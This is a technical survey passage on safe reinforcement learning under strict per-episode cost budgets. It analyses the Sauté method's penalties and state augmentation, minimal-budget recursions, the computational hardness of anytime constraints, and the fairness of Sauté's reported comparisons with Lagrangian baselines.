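The weakness arises because, as *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* observes, Sauté discounts the budget and the modified reward at different rates. With γ_c = 1, a cost at step 1,000 uses up as much budget as a cost at step 0, so delaying a cost saves no budget. But the agent learns about the limit only through the modified reward, and with γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away has almost no effect on the return.

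*Safe Value Functions* (2021) reaches the same conclusion for systems that must fail within some maximum time after entering certain states. A finite penalty is enough, but its required size grows exponentially with the time to failure divided by the agent's planning horizon, so an agent with a short horizon may need a very large penalty.

For Sauté, a simple comparison gives a bound. Suppose ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1, the task never ends, and some policy never overspends. That policy earns at least 0, so the optimal policy for the finite penalty must also earn at least 0. Let τ be the step at which its penalties start, with γ^τ = 0 if they never do. It earns at most (1 − γ^τ) / (1 − γ) before τ and loses γ^τ · n / (1 − γ) afterwards. Its average total can be 0 or more only if E[γ^τ] ≤ 1 / (n + 1), and it follows that

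P(penalties start by step k) ≤ 1 / ((n + 1) · γᵏ).

With n = 200 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 0.5% at the first step, 1.4% by step 100 and 76% by step 500. A finite penalty therefore limits how often an optimal agent overspends early on, but the bound soon becomes too loose to be useful.

When nothing is random, the bound gives a stronger result. A policy then either overspends or doesn't, so a probability below 1 has to be 0. n = 200 is therefore enough if every irreversible mistake leads to overspending within 527 steps of the last state in which the agent could still have stayed safe. For 1,000 steps, n has to exceed about 23,000. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) similarly proves that a large enough finite penalty makes the optimal policy safe when the agent can never leave an unsafe state. Its proof compares the worst case of staying safe with the best case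 of failing after the longest possible delay. The proof doesn't extend to random transitions, where an accident can be as unlikely as in the shortcut example.

### The last step of an episode

The formal reward r̃(s, z, a) depends on the value of z before the action. In a task that never ends, this only delays the first penalty by one step. In an episode of fixed length, the last action changes z too late to affect any reward. An agent with 5 units of budget left and one step to go could then incur a cost of 10 without any penalty. Making the penalty infinite wouldn't help, because there is no later reward to apply it to. The problem doesn't affect the theorems, which assume an infinite horizon, but the experiments use finite episodes.

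The wrapper shown above closes this gap by updating z before choosing the reward. OmniSafe uses the same order, so it also counts the last step against the budget. Since s, z and a determine z′, the reward is still a function of the augmented state and the action, and the process remains an ordinary Markov decision process. The agent also loses the reward for the step that exceeds the budget.

Even when the last step is penalized, overspending late in the episode brings only a small total penalty. With m steps to go, counting the current one, the discounted penalties add up to n · (1 − γᵐ) / (1 − γ). At n = 200 and γ = 0.99, that is about 1,900 for ten steps and 200 for one, compared with 20,000 in an endless task. For a gain of 3 on the final step, the agent would accept an almost 1.5% chance of overspending. An agent that can end the episode itself, for example by going right in the left/right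 example, can cut the penalties short in the same way. A single penalty of n / (1 − γ) at the moment of overspending, with no further rewards afterwards, would be the same size however late the agent overspent.

OmniSafe's 2023 code also attaches the wrong z to an episode's final observation, because it resets z to 1 first. Some algorithms use the final observation to estimate how much reward would have followed if a time limit hadn't cut the episode off. Such an algorithm would treat an overspent episode as if its whole budget were still available, and so underestimate the harm of overspending shortly before the time limit.

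### Why this differs from a price per unit of cost

A simpler approach is to train on the reward r − βc with a fixed weight β. Yu and colleagues, who proposed the smoothed multiplier, mention PPOCost as a method that does this. It penalizes every unit of cost from the first, whereas Sauté applies no penalty until the budget is gone.

A fixed price can fail to select the best permitted option at any value of β. Suppose the budget is 25 and the agent chooses once between three routes:

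| Route | Reward | Cost | Reward after a price β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Medium | 8 | 20 | 8 − 20β |
| Fast | 25 | 50 | 25 − 50β |

The medium route is the best one within budget, but no value of β leads the agent to choose it, because it beats the slow route only if β is below 0.4 and the fast route only if β is above about 0.57. When β is below 0.5, the agent takes the fast route and exceeds the budget. When β is above 0.5, it takes the slow route and uses none of it. With the Sauté reward, the agent receives 8 for the medium route and −n for the fast one, so it chooses the medium route.

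A fixed penalty β per unit of damage also doesn't depend on what happened earlier in the episode. A slip lowers the warehouse robot's reward by 10β whether it is the first or the third, so the robot has no reason to change its behavior after two slips. It always uses the wet corridor if β is below 0.31, which sometimes causes more than 25 units of damage, and always takes the detour if β is above 0.31, which has a value of 9. The Sauté reward leads to the policy from the previous section, which never exceeds the budget and has a value of 9.73. The agent needs both the changed reward and z as an input to learn this policy.

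Once the agent exceeds the limit, a fixed penalty per unit of cost works better than the Sauté penalty because it penalises each additional unit. The Sauté penalty is flat, so it doesn't grow with the size of the excess. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* criticises this, and smoother penalties are meant to correct it. An agent that ends an episode at a cost of 26 and one that ends it at 1,000 receive the same penalties if they exceeded the budget at the same step. In an endless task, all actions are equally bad once the budget is gone, so the agent has no incentive to avoid further damage.

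## When a safe policy exists and what it costs to find one

The almost-sure theorem for the infinite penalty applies only if some policy never exceeds the safety budget. Whether such a policy exists depends on the size of the budget. For damage that comes in whole units, Castellano and colleagues show how to calculate the smallest budget for which one exists.

### The minimal budget

The minimal budget k*(s, a) is the smallest remaining budget z with which the agent can take action a in state s and still have some way of never overspending afterwards. It satisfies the recursion

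k*(s, a) = max over possible s′ of { damage on the way to s′ + min over a′ of k*(s′, a′) }

The damage is 1 if the move to s′ can cause damage, and 0 otherwise. The maximum is over every next state with nonzero probability, because an almost-sure limit has to hold even after the worst of them. The minimum is there because the agent sees the next state before choosing its next action.

A robot can be in one of three states: yard, ramp or dock. If it takes the short route from the yard, it reaches the dock undamaged with probability 0.99; otherwise it skids onto the ramp and takes one unit of damage. The long route always leads to the ramp without damage. On the ramp, the robot can drop to the dock, which always does one unit of damage, or crawl. If it crawls, half the time it reaches the dock with no further damage; otherwise it slips, takes one unit of damage and stays on the ramp. The episode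 ends at the dock.

The calculation starts with zero for every action and applies the recursion again and again, each time using the numbers from the sweep before.

| Action | Start | Sweep 1 | Sweep 2 | Sweep 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yard: short route | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Yard: long route | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ramp: drop | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ramp: crawl | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

In the second sweep, for example, the worst outcome of the short route is a skid. It has a cost of 1 and leaves the robot on the ramp, where the action that needs less budget now needs 1, so the total is 2. The third sweep changes nothing, so the calculation is finished. After n sweeps, the table holds the budgets that the robot needs for the next n steps.

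A robot that starts in the yard with a budget of 0 has no safe policy. With a budget of 1, it has exactly one safe policy, which is to take the long route and then drop. With a budget of 2, it may take the short route, but it must drop if it skids.

Castellano and colleagues prove that a policy based on (s, z) is safe exactly when it takes only actions with k*(s, a) ≤ z. This rule never leads the agent into a dead end, because whatever happens after a permitted action, the remaining budget covers at least one action in the next state. At the junction in the earlier examples, the wet corridor has a minimal budget of one slip, or 10 units of damage, and the dry detour has a minimal budget of zero, so the robot with 5 units left had to take the detour.

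Starting from zero matters. If every entry in the table were 7 higher, the numbers would still satisfy the recursion, since both sides would rise by 7. A calculation that started from 7 would end at those inflated budgets and forbid actions that are safe. (With discounted costs, the recursion would use γ_c times the minimum, because z′ = (z − c) / γ_c, and for bounded costs only one bounded solution would remain.)

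The recursion doesn't involve rewards, so one table of minimal budgets works for every task in the same environment and every starting budget. An algorithm can compute the table first and then look for reward among the permitted actions. The recursion also doesn't depend on how probable an outcome is, only on whether it is possible. The short route would still need a budget of 2 if the chance of a skid fell from 1 in 100 to 1 in a billion, but it would need no budget if the chance fell to exactly zero.

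*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023) uses the same logic for forbidden states. It works backwards from the end of the episode and marks a state as unsafe if every action there could lead to an unsafe state. A safe policy exists exactly when the starting state is not marked unsafe.

### Learning it from samples

Because only possibility matters, an agent that doesn't know the environment can learn k* without estimating any probability accurately. It has to see each possible outcome once. Castellano and colleagues assume that every outcome (a next state, with or without damage) has either probability zero or a probability of at least μ, and that the learner can try any action in any state as often as it likes. Then

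N ≥ (1 / μ) · log(2 · S² · A / δ)

trials of each state-action pair are enough to find every possible outcome with probability at least 1 − δ, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. For the three-state robot, with μ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is 658 trials per pair. With 1,000 states and 10 actions it is still only about 2,000. But if the rarest outcome had a probability of one in a million, even the three-state robot would need 6.6 million trials per pair.

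Castellano and colleagues call this sample-efficient and compare it with learning a nearly optimal policy, which takes roughly 1 / ((1 − γ)³ε²) trials per pair for an error of ε in the value, or a million trials per pair at γ = 0.99 and ε = 1. By this comparison, safety is easier to learn than reward as long as the rarest outcome has a probability well above one in a million, but the outcome that matters in safety problems is often the rarest one.

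Errors in k* are also dangerous, because the only mistake a sample can make is to miss a possible outcome, which can make the learned budgets too small but never too large. With probability 1 − δ over the training samples, the agent learns a rule that is almost surely safe. This guarantee requires a value for μ from another source, since no finite number of trials can establish that an accident is impossible.

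The experiment in the same paper compares the optimal policies for the left/right example under a strict and an average limit of 5, but doesn't test the bound. In a version where going left does damage with probability 0.6, the strict policy always earns at least 5 and about 8.3 on average. The policy under the average limit has the same mean, but it earns nothing in the 11% of episodes where it goes right immediately.

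A companion paper by Castellano and colleagues, *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, presents a method that does learn from trials, for a budget of zero. With that budget, the agent can rule out an action as soon as it sees the action cause damage or lead to a state where every action is already ruled out. The paper bounds the expected number of trials needed to rule out all unsafe actions. The bound grows with the number of steps that can pass between a mistake and the damage it causes.

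In the paper's simulation, a robot moved at constant speed through a square room with an obstacle, and any collision counted as damage. The robot first spent two million episodes learning which actions to avoid. It then learned to reach a goal using only the remaining actions and succeeded in all 100 test runs. An ordinary learner succeeded in 49 of 100 after 50,000 episodes. The comparison leaves out the two million earlier episodes, so it supports the claim that a known safe set speeds up learning later tasks, but not that the whole procedure is faster.

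### When noise makes every policy unsafe

In many environments, the worst possible outcome is so bad that no useful budget would cover it. Random noise is the standard example. *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2024) considers a system that has to stay within a bounded region. If Gaussian noise disturbs the system's position at every step, no controller can keep it there with probability one, even with perfect knowledge of the dynamics, because the noise always has some probability of pushing it outside.

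This is awkward for Sootla and colleagues, whose own example of suitable transitions is Gaussian. Suppose the noise spreads in every direction, and the cost depends only on the state and comes close to some maximum c_max in part of the state space. Whatever the agent does, all its later states may fall in that part. In an episode of T steps that starts in a state without cost, every policy therefore has some chance of a total close to (T − 1) · c_max. An almost-sure limit is impossible to satisfy if the budget is smaller than (T − 1) · c_max, and otherwise has no effect because no policy can exceed the budget.

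When no policy can meet the limit, the infinite penalty makes all policies equally optimal, and the Sauté theorem on almost-sure safety doesn't apply. With a finite penalty n, the problem still has an optimal policy, but that policy's value falls without limit as n grows.

The infinite penalty can be extremely strict. Suppose a robot returns to the middle of its lane at every step, with noise of 10 cm (one standard deviation), and the hazard begins 60 cm away. Each step has about a one-in-a-billion chance of ending in the hazard. If each step there has a cost of 1 and the budget is 20, the robot overspends in a 1,000-step episode only if it lands in the hazard at least 21 times, which has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁴⁶. The infinite penalty still gives this robot the same value as one that drives straight into the hazard and stays there.

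Gaussian noise doesn't always have this effect. If the cost is fuel and the agent can choose to burn none, it can stay within any budget however strong the wind is. The noise may also be absent in the direction of the hazard, or its variance may fall to zero near the hazard and still be continuous. So a designer has to check whether noise can raise the cost regardless of what the agent does.

### A larger budget, a small risk or bounded noise

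If no safe policy exists, increasing the budget can make one possible when the worst case is finite. For example, the three-state robot has no safe policy with a budget of 0 but has one with a budget of 1. A larger budget doesn't help when noise can push the system into any state, because a budget large enough to make safety possible would permit any behavior.

A chance constraint allows a small probability δ of failure, and it can usually be met in an episode of fixed length. The linear-quadratic paper requires the system to stay within its boundaries for the whole run with probability at least 1 − δ. The boundaries must be wider for longer runs, because longer runs contain more extreme noise. They widen slowly if the noise is Gaussian, because the largest of 1,000 disturbances is typically below 4 standard deviations and the largest of a million is around 5.

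In a task that never ends, even a chance constraint may be impossible to satisfy, because a system with Gaussian noise of constant size eventually leaves any bounded region with probability one. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) shows that, to satisfy the constraint, the probability that the first violation happens at step t must shrink fast enough for the sum over all steps to stay below the permitted risk.

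The paper's example is a system that can be steered so that its expected squared distance from a target shrinks by a constant factor at each step. Suppose the factor is 0.9 and the system starts at a tenth of the distance from the target to the nearest boundary. The expected squared distance starts at 0.01 of the squared distance to the boundary, so by Markov's inequality the probability of being outside the boundary at step t is at most 0.01 × 0.9ᵗ. These probabilities sum to at most 0.1 over all steps. The noise can be unbounded, but it has to shrink to zero as the system approaches the target.

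The remaining option is to assume that the noise has a limit. If no disturbance exceeds 50 cm, the robot in the middle of its lane never touches the hazard, and the worst case in the recursion is finite again. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, treat the disturbance as an opponent that sees the agent's action and then picks the most harmful response from a fixed set. A state is safe if some policy avoids failure whatever the opponent does. For finite problems, they prove that the policy their method converges to stays in its safe set. The neural-network version had near-zero, but not zero, violations in tests.

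Their safety equation assumes the worst disturbance but averages over any other randomness in the next state. An accident with a 1% chance may therefore barely lower the safety value unless the designer counts it as a disturbance. More generally, a guarantee based on bounded noise covers only noise within the bound. It assumes away the small risk of larger noise, which is reasonable when a physical limit justifies the bound and less so when someone chose the bound to make the problem solvable.

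### How hard the problem is in general

Even when a safe policy exists, finding the best one can take too long. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2023) studies limits on the running total of costs that must hold at every step with probability one. When costs are never negative, this is equivalent to the almost-sure constraint. The paper also allows negative costs, such as refuelling.

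They show that the problem contains the knapsack problem, in which a hiker picks the most valuable set of items that stays under a weight limit. Let step i offer item i, with its value as the reward and its weight as the cost, and let the agent take it or leave it. For example, a budget of 10 and three items might look like this:

| Step | Reward for taking the item | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6 |
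| 2 | 7 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 5 |

The first item has the best ratio of reward to cost, but taking it leaves no room for another. The best policy skips it and earns 14. Knapsack is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the length of the input unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Exact planning under an anytime constraint is therefore NP-hard too, even with one state, two actions and no randomness. It stays NP-hard if the policy may choose actions at random, because every action it might take must already be safe, so always taking the best of them is just as safe and earns at least as much.

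Yet knapsack is easy when the weights are small whole numbers, because an algorithm can keep a table with one row for each amount of budget left. McMahan and Zhu make this precise with cost diversity, the largest number of different running totals of cost that the agent could have at any one step. Their exact method plans over pairs of state and running total, and its running time is proportional to the diversity times the square of the number of states. If every item has an unrelated weight, the diversity can double with each step. If each cost takes k bits to write down, the diversity is at most H · 2ᵏ⁺¹ for an episode of H steps. With H = 1,000, this bound is about 2 million for 10-bit costs and 8.6 trillion for 32-bit costs. McMahan and Zhu note that the method always runs in polynomial time in practice, because real computers use fixed precision, but that it can still need too much computation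 to be practical.

They also object that the minimal budgets of Castellano and colleagues don't necessarily make the problem efficient to solve, since it is NP-hard even with a budget of 1. This is true for fractional costs, because any knapsack problem can be rescaled to have a budget of 1. It doesn't apply to the case that Castellano and colleagues treat, where damage comes in whole units and a budget of 1 only doubles the number of states.

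Two limits are harder to handle than one, regardless of how precise the rewards are. McMahan and Zhu prove that finding any safe policy is NP-hard with at least two constraints. Suppose that each step brings a job that the agent must power from one of two batteries, and each battery holds exactly half the energy that all the jobs need. A safe policy exists only if the jobs split into two groups that need equal energy, and deciding whether a list of numbers splits this way is a well-known NP-hard problem. The minimal budget is also no longer a single number. One action might need 1 unit of the first budget and 3 of the second, while another needs 2 and 0. Neither requirement is smaller than the other, so an algorithm has to keep track of both.

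### Approximate solutions

McMahan and Zhu therefore relax the limit slightly. They round the cost of each step down to a multiple of a small unit ℓ. Rounding lowers each cost by less than ℓ, so with ℓ = ε / H, the agent exceeds the budget by at most ε over an episode of H steps. It collects at least as much reward as the best policy that respects the original budget. For 100 steps, costs of at most 1 and ε = 1, there are about 10,000 running totals to consider, however irregular the costs are.

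If the budget is strict, the same algorithm can run with a budget of d − ε, so that total spending stays within d even with the overspend. But this can reduce the reward a lot, because the best achievable reward jumps as the budget changes. In the knapsack example, lowering the budget from 10 to 9.9 rules out the pair of smaller items and cuts the best reward from 14 to 9.

McMahan and Zhu tested how much this matters on random knapsack problems with 10 to 50 steps. The strict and relaxed versions earned similar amounts even in the worst of ten trials, so large jumps seem to be uncommon in random problems. In their timing tests, the exact method took about a minute for 15 steps, while the approximation handled 100 steps in 2 seconds with a permitted overspend of 10% and took under a thousandth of a second with a permitted overspend of 100%. But the costs lay between 0 and 1 and the budgets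 were 15 and 100, so no policy could have overspent. At the 100% setting, the rounding unit was at least 1, and every cost rounded down to zero. The timing tests show how quickly the tables grow but provide little evidence of how well the method handles a tight limit.

Two later papers narrow the gap between hardness and approximation. One of them, *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024), gives a fully polynomial-time approximation scheme for almost-sure and anytime constraints. For any chosen error tolerance, the scheme finds a policy that satisfies the constraint and comes within that tolerance of the best reward, in time polynomial in the size of the problem and the inverse of the tolerance. The scheme can't extend to two anytime constraints unless P = NP, because finding any policy that satisfies both is NP-hard.

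For the wider class, *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that gives up no reward but may exceed the budget by up to ε. The result covers almost-sure, chance and expected-cost constraints, and McMahan describes it as the first of its kind for chance constraints, for mixtures of different constraints and for continuous states. A matching lower bound shows that no polynomial-time algorithm for this whole class can avoid exceeding the budget, again unless P = NP.

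### How the number of states grows

With whole-number costs and a single budget, the state space grows moderately. If an environment has 1,000 states and a budget of 100, z can take 101 values, from 0 to 100, which gives 101,000 augmented states, not counting those where the budget is already overspent. Each additional budget of 100 multiplies this number by 101.

| Budgets of 100 | Augmented states |
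|---|---|
| None | 1,000 |
| One | 101,000 |
| Two | 10.2 million |
| Three | 1.03 billion |

Checking whether a safe policy exists for a single budget takes less work, because k* has only one number for each original state and action. The larger table is necessary when the goal is also to maximize reward, because the best achievable reward depends on exactly how much budget is left.

Learning can become harder more slowly than planning does. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL*, study episodes with several budgets and measure regret, the reward an agent loses while learning. A standard algorithm treats every combination of state and budgets as a separate state. Its regret bound grows with the square root of the number of combinations, so with three budgets of 100 each, the bound is about 1,000 times larger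 than without budgets.

Most of that learning is redundant, because the robot's movement doesn't depend on its budgets and each budget changes by subtraction. By estimating only the original transitions and the distribution of the costs, Chen and colleagues reduce the factor from 1,000 to about the square root of 3, ignoring logarithmic factors. This doesn't reduce the computation, because their algorithm still has to plan over every combination. Its running time therefore grows exponentially with the number of constraints, which they consider unavoidable.

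Their setting is also weaker than an almost-sure limit, although they present it as a hard constraint. An episode stops when a budget runs out, but the agent keeps the reward it has already collected. McMahan and Zhu point out that this can make exceeding the budget worthwhile. The definition supports their point, because an agent near the end of an episode has almost no future reward to lose.

Yu and colleagues find the same split between learning and planning under an average limit. Their method for endless tasks tracks the accumulated violation on a fine grid and only has to learn the original transitions. With S states and A actions, planning over T steps takes on the order of S² · A · T^{5/2} operations. This counts as efficient because the exponent is fixed, but it comes to about 10¹⁵ operations for 100 states, 10 actions and 10,000 steps.

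### What neural networks change

A neural network takes the augmented state as input instead of storing a row for each one, so three budgets add three numbers to its input, and what it learns at z = 50 carries over to z = 51 without separate practice. This lets Sauté run on robots with dozens of continuous measurements, where a table is impossible. Because the update of z is known, an algorithm that stores past experience can also reuse one recorded step with many different values of z, calculating what the next z would have been for each. Sootla and colleagues warn that extra budgets could make learning less efficient and that a Lagrangian method might need fewer samples. They suggest exploiting the known update as a possible remedy.

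The hardness results apply to every algorithm, including one that trains a network. A network works well when the best action changes gradually with the budget. In the knapsack example, the best first action changes abruptly when the budget reaches 10, and a network that smooths over this point will give the wrong action on one side of it. Training also has to visit enough combinations of state and remaining budgets, and with several budgets many of these combinations will be rare.

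The exact method of McMahan and Zhu returns "infeasible" when no safe policy exists, but training a network with a finite penalty always produces a policy. If that policy sometimes exceeds the safety budget, the designer can't tell from the result alone whether the training was too short, the penalty was too small, or no policy can stay within the budget.

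## Reported results against Lagrangian methods

In the Sauté paper, Sootla and colleagues used four kinds of simulated task to test whether trained policies stay within their budget.

| Task | Aim | Source of cost | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum swing-up | Swing a hanging pole upright | Pole angles around 25° from upright | 30 |
| Double pendulum | Balance two linked poles | First pole at angles around 25° from upright | 40 |
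| Reacher | Move a robot arm to a target | Arm inside an unsafe region | 10 |
| Point Goal and Car Goal | Drive a robot to a goal | Each step inside an unsafe region near the goal | 20 |

In both pendulum tasks, a step has a cost of 1 when the pole leans 25° to one side, and the cost falls linearly to 0 at 50° on either side of that angle. A step with the pole exactly upright has a cost of 0.5, so the agent has to use some of its budget to do the task. Double pendulum episodes last at most 200 steps, and a budget of 40 covers 80 steps with the pole upright.

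The two Goal tasks are variants of tasks in Safety Gym, a suite of robot-navigation problems from OpenAI. The robot starts at a random place and senses its surroundings with simulated lidar, and the episode ends when it reaches the goal. For Reacher, the formula in the appendix assigns a cost of at least 75 to every step in the unsafe region. This is hard to reconcile with the reported totals between 4 and 20, so the exact cost is unclear.

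Most comparisons are with the unconstrained algorithm, its Lagrangian version and CPO. For Reacher and the Goal tasks, Sootla and colleagues added PID-Lagrangian and a Lagrangian method that limits CVaR instead of the mean. They trained each method with five random seeds and ran each policy for 100 test episodes, or 25 for PETS.

### Average cost and single episodes

On the pendulum swing-up, no test episode of Sauté PPO, Sauté TRPO or Sauté SAC exceeded the budget, whereas some episodes of CPO and of each Lagrangian version did. MBPO and PETS, which learn a model of the environment, also stayed within the budget once Sootla and colleagues wrapped the environment, but they lost some return (the total ordinary reward of an episode).

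The later experiments use only TRPO. Sootla and colleagues chose it partly because Sauté's return fell less far below the Lagrangian version's with TRPO than with PPO or SAC. The later figures may therefore understate how much the stricter limit reduces return with other algorithms.

On the double pendulum, Lagrangian TRPO and CPO met the budget of 40 on average, but their costs varied widely between episodes. Their policies favored return from some starting positions and low cost from others, and some episodes looked like those of an unconstrained agent. This is the behavior of policy B from the first section, learned here in an environment with deterministic dynamics. Sauté TRPO had the best results overall.

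For the comparison with PID-Lagrangian, Sootla and colleagues used data logged during training, as Stooke and colleagues had done, instead of separate test episodes. In the table below, each cost entry gives the mean, the 90% quantile and the 99% quantile. A 99% quantile of 9.12 means 99% of the recorded costs were no higher than 9.12.

| Method | Reacher: return | Reacher: cost (budget 10) | Point Goal: return | Point Goal: cost (budget 20) | Car Goal: return | Car Goal: cost (budget 20) |
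|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained TRPO | −60.85 | 18.15, 19.14, 19.36 | 2.89 | 16.18, 52.00, 55.08 | 2.96 | 19.88, 52.00, 68.02 |
| Sauté TRPO | −61.35 | 4.51, 8.78, 9.12 | 2.77 | 0.19, 0.00, 0.00 | 2.81 | 0.22, 0.00, 0.00 |
| CPO | −60.88 | 9.95, 11.69, 13.18 | 2.93 | 17.92, 52.00, 58.04 | 2.91 | 16.75, 53.00, 73.00 |
| Lagrangian TRPO | −61.15 | 6.44, 12.44, 14.85 | 2.96 | 19.21, 52.00, 55.05 | 2.91 | 16.65, 51.00, 64.07 |
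| PID-Lagrangian | −61.17 | 5.68, 10.02, 10.94 | 2.90 | 18.24, 52.00, 59.78 | 2.91 | 13.72, 48.00, 83.00 |
| CVaR-Lagrangian | −60.91 | 7.81, 13.90, 17.41 | 2.90 | 0.93, 0.00, 33.02 | 2.72 | 1.02, 0.00, 39.00 |

On Reacher, only Sauté has a 99% quantile below the budget. PID-Lagrangian's is slightly above it, and its return is slightly higher than Sauté's. Sootla and colleagues report that none of the Lagrangian methods converged on this task, so the Lagrangian results come from unfinished training.

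The Goal tasks show the largest differences. On Point Goal, the unconstrained agent has a mean cost of 16 but a 90% quantile of 52, and Lagrangian TRPO has almost the same figures. These figures are consistent with a robot that usually misses the unsafe region but drives through it in about three episodes out of ten, at a cost of around 52. A whole crossing would exceed the budget of 20, so an agent that must stay within that budget in every episode has to go around the region.

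This explains part of Sauté's near-zero cost, but a mean of 0.19 under a budget of 20 still suggests more caution than the task required, since the robot could have cut across a corner of the region for up to 20 steps. The caution lowered the return modestly, to 2.77 compared with 2.96 for Lagrangian TRPO. Sootla and colleagues report that most Sauté episodes earned as much as the Lagrangian ones. A few episodes in which the policy prioritized safety over the task lowered the average.

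Some Sauté episodes exceeded the budget. On Car Goal, the mean cost is 0.22 and the 99% quantile is zero. At most 1% of the recorded costs were therefore above zero, and those must average about 22 or more, above the budget of 20. The plots of the separate test episodes also show a few violations on the Goal tasks.

### Removing the parts one at a time

Sootla and colleagues also trained Sauté TRPO without the reshaped reward, and then without the remaining budget z in the state.

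Without the reshaped reward, the agent behaved much like unconstrained TRPO on the double pendulum. It could observe z, but its reward did not depend on z.

Without z, the agent's return on the double pendulum fell considerably, and its costs were far below the budget. Like the warehouse robot that doesn't observe z, it had to act as if little budget remained.

On the pendulum swing-up, however, the agent without z did nearly as well as the full method. Every test episode started from about the same position, so z followed nearly the same course each time, and observing it added little. Sootla and colleagues conclude that the effect of z is easy to overlook. Their swing-up results therefore mainly support the reshaped reward, and the double pendulum results are better evidence for adding z.

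They then varied the penalty n on the double pendulum. The table gives the results after 600 epochs, with task costs converted to returns.

| Penalty n | Return: 5% quantile, mean, 95% quantile | Cost: mean, 95% quantile (budget 40) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.5, 74.9, 86.7 | 37.56, 39.68 |
| 10 | 64.3, 71.7, 83.0 | 38.38, 39.47 |
| 100 | 72.7, 79.3, 91.2 | 37.71, 39.69 |
| 1,000 | 80.2, 84.0, 89.2 | 38.15, 39.40 |
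| 10,000 | 67.2, 79.0, 86.7 | 38.09, 39.50 |
| 100,000 | 67.2, 76.4, 85.8 | 37.92, 39.45 |

Even n = 0 keeps at least 95% of the costs within the budget. Ordinary rewards in this task lie between 0 and 1, so an agent that overspends under n = 0 loses the reward it could have earned by balancing the poles for the rest of the episode. However, it has no reason to avoid overspending at the very end.

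If a balanced step earns close to 1, a return of about 80 corresponds to about 80 balanced steps, which is the number a budget of 40 allows at 0.5 per step. This is consistent with an agent that balances the poles until its budget is almost gone and then lets them fall. Unlike the Goal robots, this agent uses nearly all of its budget.

The table stops at the 95% quantile, so it can't show rare violations. In the paper's plots, the number of outlying episodes falls as n rises from 0 to 100 and grows again at 10,000 and 100,000. Sootla and colleagues attribute the increase to numerical problems, because such penalties are far larger than the rewards, which are below 1. In practice, this limits the advice to make n large. Mean return is highest at n = 1,000, not at the n = 200 used in their other double-pendulum experiments, but with five seeds the differences may be noise.

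### Did the methods have the same target?

The Lagrangian methods were trained to keep the average cost within the budget, whereas Sauté was trained to keep the cost of every episode within it. Sootla and colleagues acknowledge this when they call their formulation completely different from PID-Lagrangian's. Counting the episodes that exceed the budget therefore tests the Lagrangian methods against a constraint they were not trained to meet.

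The mismatch is worse on the Goal tasks. Sootla and colleagues set the budget of 20 to the average cost of unconstrained TRPO, and in the table above that average is 16.18 on Point Goal and 19.88 on Car Goal, so an agent that ignores cost already satisfies the average limit. Little then pushes a Lagrangian method's multiplier above zero, which explains why Lagrangian TRPO, PID-Lagrangian and CPO look so much like the unconstrained agent. On these two tasks, Sauté outperformed methods whose constraint was effectively inactive.

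The CVaR baseline is a fairer comparison because it targets the high-cost episodes. With α = 0.01, the algorithm in the appendix averages the worst 1% of episodes, which is much closer to an almost-sure limit than the CVaR formula in the paper, where the same setting would give almost a plain mean. On both Goal tasks, this baseline cut the mean cost to about 1 and the 90% quantile to zero, with a higher return than Sauté on Point Goal and a lower one on Car Goal. But its 99% quantiles of 33 and 39 are above the budget, and the average of the worst 1% can't be lower than the 99% quantile, so the method had not met its own constraint. It has to estimate that average from very little data, since the worst 1% of 100 episodes is a single episode.

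Lagrangian methods can also be trained with the strict target of zero cost. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) tested ten existing methods with a cost limit of zero on Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. On the harder version of Point Goal, Lagrangian PPO completed 47% of its episodes without cost and Lagrangian TRPO 79%. When the return of every violating episode was counted as zero, Lagrangian PPO averaged 1.3 and Lagrangian TRPO 0.09, so the safer method had lost almost all of its reward.

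These results support the claim that lowering the average limit is a poor way to obtain strict safety. They don't show that Sauté would do better, because Wagner and colleagues did not test it. Testing it with a limit of zero would also evaluate only half of the method, since observing z doesn't help when the budget is zero.

### Hazards, tuning and sample size

Safety Gym normally places its hazards at random in each episode. Sootla and colleagues fixed the unsafe region so that problems no policy could solve would not distort the results. This choice is reasonable because their method's main theorem requires a safe policy to exist. It also makes the task easier, because the policy can learn where one region is instead of learning to avoid whatever its sensors detect.

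Tuning effort differed between tasks. On the double pendulum and Reacher, Sootla and colleagues searched over four settings for Lagrangian TRPO and left Sauté at its defaults, which should favor the Lagrangian method. On the Goal tasks, where Sauté's reported advantage is largest, they searched for better Sauté settings and left unconstrained TRPO, Lagrangian TRPO and CPO at their defaults. The final Sauté settings for these tasks use 10,000 steps of experience per epoch instead of the default 1,000, so Sauté may also have had more data for each update.

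Sootla and colleagues describe the pendulum policies as safe with probability one because no test episode exceeded the budget, but tests can't establish that. A policy that exceeds the budget in 0.6% of episodes still has about a 5% chance of showing no violation in 500 independent episodes. For PETS, with 125 episodes, the corresponding violation rate is 2.4%.

The 500 episodes come from only five trained policies, so they are not independent tests of the method either. Even if training produced an unsafe policy 45% of the time, all five would be safe in about 5% of such experiments. The 45% figure matters more than the 0.6% to anyone who plans to train a new policy.

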